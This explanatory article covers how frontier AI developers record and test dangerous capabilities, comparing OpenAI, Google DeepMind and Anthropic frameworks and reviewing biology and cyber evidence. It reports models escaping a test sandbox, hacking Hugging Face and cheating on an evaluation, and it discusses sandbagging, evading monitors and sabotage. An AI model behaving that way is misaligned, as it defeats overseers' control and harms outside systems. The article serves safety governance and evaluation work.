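# Capability inventories and continuous monitoring of frontier AI models

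## What a capability inventory is

A capability inventory is a developer's running record of what its AI models can do. For each domain, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or the automation of AI research, it shows how close each model has come to levels of ability that the developer considers dangerous. Developers use the inventory to decide what safeguards a model needs, whether to release it and when to test it again.

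These inventories cover frontier models, the most capable models of their day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed number of parameters or amount of training computation. Its boundary shifts with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. The record is hard to keep because a model's abilities can change during training, at release and for months afterwards, sometimes without any change to the model itself.

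### How a model comes about, and when its abilities change

Developers build a frontier model in stages. The first is pre-training, a very large run in which software adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of documents. The model gets its broad knowledge and much of its raw ability from this run. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Staff can test a checkpoint, but they have to interpret the results carefully. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

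In post-training, the developer trains the pre-trained model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. It also teaches the model to refuse some requests, which can hide its abilities from a tester. Large gains can now come without a new pre-training run. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

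After release, the developer may update the model, and the developer or its customers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can add skill in a narrow field or remove refusals. A model's abilities can also grow without any change to its weights. A model that fails a task in a plain chat window may complete it when given a command line and a scaffold, which is software that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. More computing time per answer can have the same effect, and users keep finding better prompts. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign as a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, can require signatories to update their report on a model after changes such as further post-training, additional tools or more computation at the time of use.

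### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Suppose a user asks a model to write an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer, and the model declines. The refusal is evidence about the model's propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use, but it doesn't establish the model's capability, which is what it can do when set up and prompted well. The same model might write a working exploit for a user who disguises the request as a classroom exercise, or for a thief who has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away. Refusal training is a safeguard, a measure meant to keep a capability from causing harm. Other safeguards include filters on the model's inputs and outputs and limits on who may use it.

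*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) distinguishes "dangerous capability evaluations", which test what a model can do, from "alignment evaluations", which test its propensity to apply those abilities for harm. A capability inventory mainly records what a model can do. Anthropic explained the reason for this focus in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which defined the next danger level by a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not safety features would stop the model from using them. Anthropic reasoned that anyone holding the weights could almost certainly remove refusal training for less than 1% of the original training cost.

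Testers therefore often work on special copies of a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers maintain "low-refusal" versions only for assessment, because safety training hides abilities that even poorly resourced attackers could reach through basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). Testing the ordinary version is also useful, but it measures the model and its safeguards together.

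### Tests, thresholds and system cards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in one domain. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to use evaluations, which vary widely in cost. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. This takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts regard as a barrier to serious harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work, and can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless stand-in for much of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the groups is the uplift, or how much better people do with the model's help. Simulations measure risk most directly, but they are too expensive for developers to run for every model.

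Many of the cheaper tests are rule-out tests. If a model does badly at an essential step, the developer has some reason to think it is below the danger level. A good score does not prove that the model is above that level, since an attacker would still need materials, money and time, which these tests cannot measure.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, computing power or extra training. A low score may come from a clumsy prompt or a broken tool, and testers can't tell this from the score alone. The Forum advises testers to aim for what a realistic adversary could achieve with the resources and techniques available.

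A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. The names differ (OpenAI uses High and Critical, and Google uses Critical Capability Levels), but the logic is broadly the same. In one report, the Frontier Model Forum describes this logic as an "if-then" structure: if a model reaches the threshold, the developer must consider separately whether its safeguards are good enough for release or further training.

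"Capability inventory" describes a set of documents: the framework that fixes the categories and thresholds, the internal capability reports, the system cards and the periodic risk reports. A system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model, contains only part of this information. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces how a concern about capability reaches the public. The developer first sets thresholds, tests the model, designs safeguards and reviews the results internally, and then chooses which parts to publish in a system card or similar document. No developer appears to publish a single document called a capability inventory. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists policies from twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their titles include "Risk Management Framework" and "AGI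 Readiness Policy", but none is called a capability inventory.

### A sample entry

The closest thing to a standard form is the Model Report that signatories of the EU Code send to the European AI Office. According to the Code's text in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, the report should include the model versions in use, the tests and how the developer scored them, how it elicited the model's capabilities, comparisons with human performance, the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. The entry below has a similar structure, but the model and all the figures are invented.

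| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Cybersecurity |
| Threat scenario | A criminal group with modest skills uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its files |
| Tests | 40 intrusion tasks in a simulated network, 10 attempts at each |
| Model version | Example-4, release candidate 2, low-refusal copy |
| Elicitation used | Command line, scaffold with memory, eight hours per attempt, best of three prompts |
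| Score with uncertainty | 31% of attempts succeeded (95% interval: 19% to 43%) |
| Distance to threshold | 19 points below the alert threshold (50%), 39 points below the capability threshold (70%) |
| Date | 14 March 2026 |
| Conditions that would void it | Further post-training; new tools; a longer time limit; a published technique that clearly raises scores on similar models; six months without a new test |

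The alert threshold is 20 points below the capability threshold, so a model should cross it first. This gap is the safety buffer. Here even the top of the uncertainty interval, 43%, is below the alert threshold, so the developer could reasonably record that the model has not reached it.

That conclusion depends on the quality of the elicitation. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, but not for the possibility that a better scaffold would have doubled the score. Somebody also had to judge that success on 70% of simulated tasks represents a real danger to hospitals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of the hardest parts of such assessments is determining whether a test score translates into meaningfully lower barriers to harm.

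### Origins in 2023

Anthropic's policy, in force from 19 September 2023, was the first published framework. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, on level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, including a complete rewrite as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to the version log copied on the Longterm Wiki.

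OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023 and looked more like an inventory. It centred on a Scorecard, which OpenAI promised to update frequently. The Scorecard had rows for cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, model autonomy, and "unknown unknowns". OpenAI would rate the risk in each row as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower.

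The beta also gave an example of the evidence that might support a score. For a "low" in cybersecurity, OpenAI imagined a trial in which professionals looked for weaknesses in badly configured web servers with and without the model's help. The results were placeholders, with an X where the percentage would go. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework was underspecified, with only illustrative tests and no Scorecard yet launched. The objection was fair, because OpenAI said it was adopting the document immediately. In April 2025 the company renamed the Scorecard, and its successors, the Capabilities Reports, assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

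### Why one test before release was not enough

Neither company planned to rely on a single examination at the end of development, partly because some dangers arise before release. Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, since a thief could take the weights, or the model could act on its own inside the company, before any customer had seen it. Such risks were speculative in 2023 and are less so now. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 CSIS guide by Carter Musheno, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

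A model can also cross a capability threshold during training, between two tests. To address this, Anthropic set its tests to trigger somewhat below the level it was concerned about, and to repeat during training often enough that a model should not cross that margin between tests. It also added a test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can happen without a new large training run.

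A negative test result is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic conceded that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. Its policy therefore required that, if a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

OpenAI also wanted forecasts alongside test results, because stronger security takes months to build and a company that discovers a dangerous ability just before release has too little time to prepare. It gave a hypothetical example in which its staff discover a much more effective way of prompting, and new projections then put cybersecurity risk at "critical" within six months, once the next model finishes training. The discovery doesn't change any model's weights, but the company has to revise its estimates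 and begin work on safeguards at once.

The EU has since written continuous assessment into its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and run lighter tests at trigger points throughout its life. They may define these points by time, training computation, stage of development or the tools a model can use. The field still has no consensus on how to design tests that stay valid while models change this quickly, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

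## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic organise their inventories

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each organise their inventory through a published framework that sets which domains staff monitor, where the thresholds lie and what reports staff write. The companies have borrowed from one another, so their frameworks share a good deal of vocabulary but less of their content. A model could cross a threshold at one company while staying below the nearest equivalent at another.

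### OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 beta, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model to the harm. It must be measurable, so that OpenAI can follow it with tests. It must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be net new, meaning that nobody could have caused the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

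OpenAI's Tracked Categories are the three areas that meet all five criteria. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research, including work on the model itself). Another five areas are Research Categories, which OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. These are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological capabilities, the undermining of safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real conditions. Sandbagging affects every other entry because it can make a dangerous model look weak. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

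Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases an existing danger. At Critical, it creates a new kind of threat. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

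OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development. In 2025 it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI records a model's capabilities in a Capabilities Report. Before a release, staff run a set of automated tests, each with a score set in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. They write up the results, along with anything that affects how to read them, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as testing by outside experts. It weighs the scores with other evidence and does not treat them as decisive. It also reviews a separate Safeguards Report. OpenAI's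 leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the newer document covers a wider range of harm. Under it, a risk is systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

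The governance framework sorts capabilities into three tiers. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical definitions from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word. Tier 1 covers capabilities below those levels, such as help with hacking that is no better than public resources. OpenAI had removed the labels "low" and "medium" from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because they played no part in its operations, so tier 1 restores a level below High that the company had dropped.

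A third table covers loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At tier 1, a model can complete multi-step tasks but deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted. At tier 2, it does the sustained work of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. OpenAI also lists harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, reasoning that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

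### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, dated 17 April. To set its thresholds, Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of capabilities the model would need, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The framework sets one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one for cyberattacks, one for harmful manipulation and two for machine learning research.

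Google's definitions are looser than OpenAI's. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google doesn't specify what sort of target the model must defeat or how much of the attack it must carry out alone. This lets assessors consider attacks that nobody listed in advance, but makes their conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

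Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. (OpenAI uses "tracked" differently, for the domains that concern it most.) Google has defined two so far. A model reaches the CBRN level if its help to groups with low or medium resources creates a material risk of an attack on this smaller scale. It reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

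A model at a Tracked Capability Level already poses a risk that Google thinks it must manage, whereas reaching an alert threshold only means that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment.

Google's main record is the critical capability assessment, which estimates how close a model is to each level. If the model has reached one, staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards. For a Critical Capability Level, they must also provide a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The "appropriate governance function" then decides on release. Google does not name this body, whereas OpenAI identifies its advisory group and the board committee above it. Google's framework also sets no schedule for public reports. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level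 poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It lists its thresholds in a table with four rows. The first covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The second covers novel weapons of this kind. A model meets this threshold if it lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require hiring one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

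The third row, on misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities, so the same model could cross the threshold in one organisation but not in another. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might influence the training of its successors. The fourth row covers automated research.

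Anthropic's table has no row for cybersecurity. A model that could break into well-defended systems without help might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold and Google's cyber level without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's table, unless its skills also mattered for sabotage or automated research. In the policy, Anthropic gives no specific reason for the omission and says only that it wants the document to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Its public reports must cover at least the four rows, but they can also discuss cyberattacks.

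Each threshold has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic puts the results in Risk Reports, which it issues every three to six months rather than with each release. A Risk Report covers every publicly released model. It also covers an internal model if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each model, the report gives test results, safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic also says whether it believes it has crossed any of the thresholds, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI splits this material between a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report,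 as Anthropic did from October 2024. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report, and outside reviewers see some of them.

### Where the lists differ

| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category: High and Critical | One Critical and one Tracked Capability Level | Two rows, for known and novel weapons |
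| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Part of the CBRN levels | No row |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category: High and Critical | One Critical Capability Level | No row |
| Manipulation | Outside the Preparedness Framework; in the governance framework, without tiers | One Critical Capability Level, exploratory | No row |
| Automated AI research | Tracked Category: High and Critical | Two Critical Capability Levels | One row |
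| Misalignment and loss of control | Several Research Categories; three mostly exploratory tiers in the governance framework | One Tracked Capability Level | One row, dependent on use |

Only two domains have a full threshold in all three schemes: biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Even in these domains, the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's threshold is the hardest to reach in this respect, because a model has to add more to count as dangerous when the comparison group already has a capable chatbot.

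### One capability under three definitions

OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical capability can be far apart, as they are for automated AI research. OpenAI rates a model High if its effect equals "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown by either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from o1 to o3, compressed to four weeks.

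Google defines two capability levels for AI development, acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

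Anthropic has a single threshold that a model can cross in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what they cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, to double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. The acceleration counts only if automation is a plausible major cause and the trend looks likely to lead to still faster progress.

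The four models below are invented, and the verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Invented model | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a strong assistant to every researcher, but a shortage of chips keeps overall progress at its old pace | High | Below both levels | Below |
| Raises the pace of progress to 1.5 times the old rate | High | Arguably at the acceleration level | Below |
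| Raises the pace to 2.5 times the old rate, with humans still directing the work | High | At the acceleration level | Crossed, if further acceleration looks likely |
| Can replace the whole research staff at four times their cost, but nobody has yet put it to work | Critical only if its research is superhuman | Probably below the automation level, because of the cost | Crossed |

OpenAI's High threshold is the easiest to reach because it concerns how much a model helps individual researchers, regardless of its effect on the field as a whole. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. Google's threshold says "substantially" without giving a number, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a model that raises the pace of progress by half meets it.

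Another awkward case is a model that prevents a slowdown without speeding up progress. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved as easy ideas ran out, but AI assistance kept it steady. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not cross its threshold, because the AI assistance might continue to offset the slowdown. Google's comparison with historical rates suggests the same conclusion, but OpenAI could still rate the model High.

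Thresholds based on how much a model speeds up research depend on the company as well as the model. A new checkpoint that nobody has used yet has not accelerated anything, however capable it is, and the same weights would speed up research more at a developer with spare computing power. OpenAI recognises part of this problem by calling the superhuman agent a "leading" indicator and the faster pace a "lagging" one.

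The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. In this category, OpenAI asks only for stronger security at High, and at Critical it would halt development until it had specified safeguards. Google recommends much tighter protection of the model's weights and requires a safety case before public release or risky internal use, but not before further development. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, a full log of its critical AI development work, and outside review of its Risk Report. It commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, which depend on its competitors.

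### How entries change

The lists in these frameworks still change. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, which had been a row in its 2023 Scorecard. The company argued that many of the risks need society-wide solutions and do not fit its criteria for severe harm. It moved persuasion to other policies, including investigations of influence operations and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts were divided in their reactions. OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It may be the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, because propaganda usually works slowly.

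Google, by contrast, had added harmful manipulation by version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, and version 3.1 raised the recommended security for it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google agrees that such harm would develop relatively slowly and that society has defences against it. It treats the slower pace as a reason to avoid very costly security but, unlike OpenAI, kept the capability on its list. OpenAI reintroduced manipulation in May 2026 through its governance framework, but neither of its two documents sets a threshold for it.

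Other entries have been split, downgraded or merged. In 2025 OpenAI divided its "model autonomy" entry into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories because their threat models were less mature. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list, reasoning that much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. In April 2026 Google merged an exploratory entry on misalignment into its machine learning research domain.

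Anthropic has revised its entries most often. In October 2024 it turned its original threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it had concluded that such abilities did not by themselves call for stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has redefined automated research twice, in April and July, and novel weapons once. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Because the definitions change, a statement like "below the automated research threshold" is clear only with the version number.

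### The dispute over Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's early policy tied its AI Safety Levels to lists of required controls. The company would not train or release a model capable enough to need the next level until the matching safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 dropped that structure for future models. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its current protections, which include filters against weapons requests and controls against theft of the weights. For more capable models, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make about risk but does not specify which controls would support it.

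Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, it says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and that its fixed lists had proved too rigid. Second, it argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

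Anyone who valued the old policy for its firmness has grounds to object, because Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It has replaced that promise with public goals that it says are "not hard commitments". Every other developer can also use the argument from competition. If they all accept it, none will stop first, and a policy meant to restrain the race will be used to justify staying in it.

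Another objection is that outsiders can check whether a company has installed a listed control much more easily than whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, noting that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties, probably governments, to decide which arguments are adequate.

The new policy keeps some firm conditions. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. These promises address the point about racing in principle,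 but to tell whether they apply, Anthropic would need to know about rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards, and it expects that it will often lack this information. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to its own judgement.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google may consider the capabilities and protections of other public models when it decides whether a release adds much danger. OpenAI's policy is the strictest of the three on paper because it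 sets a minimum level for its safeguards.

After the rewrite, Anthropic still tests its models and reports whether they have crossed its thresholds, but an entry in this inventory is now less closely tied to a specific action by the company.

### What other developers' policies share

The three leading companies belong to a larger group of developers with similar policies. METR compared the policies of twelve developers and lists nine common elements. They include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, a timetable for tests before release, during training and afterwards, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Another is a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the developer has suitable safeguards. METR stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk. The list was in circulation by August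 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the element on halting development now applies to Anthropic only with qualification.

### OpenAI's promised revision

OpenAI's framework may be the next to change. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date for the change. The announcement followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical cybersecurity threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the plan more strongly, as a rewrite.

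There is also some doubt about who will maintain the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework so far. Its *Safety* news page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training through to deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers much of what the revision was meant to cover, but OpenAI presented it as an explanation of its practices.

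The delay matters because OpenAI said in April 2025, when it had no Critical models, that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first Critical model, in cybersecurity. The announcement linked to the 2025 framework.

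## The domains tested and the evidence from each

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra covers only cybersecurity. The evidence is strongest in that domain because testers can build a computer network and see whether a model breaks into it. In biology, researchers have run randomised trials with human participants, but the results depend heavily on whether the participants work at a screen or at a laboratory bench. There is plenty of evidence about automated AI research, but most of it comes from the companies' own records, and much of it has more than one reasonable interpretation. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are still exploratory.

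In every domain, testers measure a substitute for the harm they fear. They identify the steps an attacker would have to take, choose one they can reproduce safely, and test the model on it. The result can mislead if the test measures that step badly or if the step is not the main obstacle to an attack.

### What a rule-out test can establish

Rule-out tests are more informative when a model fails than when it passes. In a hypothetical example, staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model is above a capability threshold. Models above the threshold pass the test 95% of the time, and models below it pass 60% of the time. Failing the test would lower the chance that the new model is above the threshold to about 3%, while passing would raise it only to about 28%.

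A pass therefore leaves the developer without an answer, and it has to decide how to act in the meantime. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote of its preliminary results that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". This is a weaker claim than that Astra had reached the level. A developer that responds to both claims in the same way will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which wastes money and time, but it avoids waiting for proof that may come too late.

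### Biology and chemistry

The main fear in the biological and chemical domain is that a model will help someone cause an epidemic or a mass poisoning that they could not have managed alone. The easiest indirect test is to give the model exam questions about laboratory methods, including how to troubleshoot experiments. Staff compare its scores with those of specialists and can repeat the exam at every checkpoint.

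Specialists also write the questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, discussed below, notes that two such question sets, VCT and LAB-Bench, use technical language that a beginner would not, yet people often take the scores as a sign of how much a model would help beginners. A novice may not know what to ask next, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Expert red-teaming partly addresses this problem. Biologists or chemists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, then judge whether its answers go beyond what they could have found in the literature. They can follow up on a vague answer, which isn't possible with a fixed exam. But the verdict still depends on the opinions of a few people who already know what a good answer looks like.

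Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, all done on a computer. One group could use AI models, and the control group had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than the control group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and even the low end of that range is a large effect.

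The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them. In a developer's inventory, a model's own exam score may therefore overstate what a beginner would achieve with it, while a trial with beginners may understate what a more skilful user would achieve.

Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people mostly learn by doing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial so far of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group completed the core series, which was the trial's main outcome.

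The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, people with AI needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit, so the trial does not establish that the models were useless in the lab. So few people in either group finished the series that the trial could have detected only a very large difference in completion.

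The two trials are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of answers, and a beginner with a correct answer still has to do the physical work in the laboratory. A developer that relied on the computer-based result would probably overestimate the danger from novices. The laboratory result is limited by its age, since it tested the models of mid-2025, and a trial that takes months to run and analyse will always describe models that developers have since replaced. It also tested only beginners, so it provides little evidence about how much a model might help a trained scientist.

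There is less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic group biological and chemical weapons together in their frameworks, but both of these trials tested biology. Obtaining and handling toxic chemicals presents different obstacles from growing cells, so a developer has no good reason to assume the uplift would be the same.

### Cyberattacks

A cyber test can come much closer to the real harm. The tester owns the target, so the model can carry out a real attack on it, and software can check whether the attack worked.

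The simpler tests are challenge sets. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the tester hides a piece of text inside a program or system, and the model has to defeat the protection to read it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, has used 95 of these challenges since 2023. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the hardest group and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. AISI said the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 solved one difficult challenge in under 11 minutes for $1.73.

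Another set, FrontierCyber, uses real systems grouped by how hard its designers expect them to be. The security testing company Irregular tested Astra on it in collaboration with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15%).

A single challenge isolates one skill, whereas a real intrusion needs many successful steps in a row. If an attack has 32 steps and the attacker cannot retry a failed step, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish the attack in about 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 72%. A modest gain on separate challenges can therefore produce a large gain on complete attacks, which testers who rely only on challenge sets may not anticipate.

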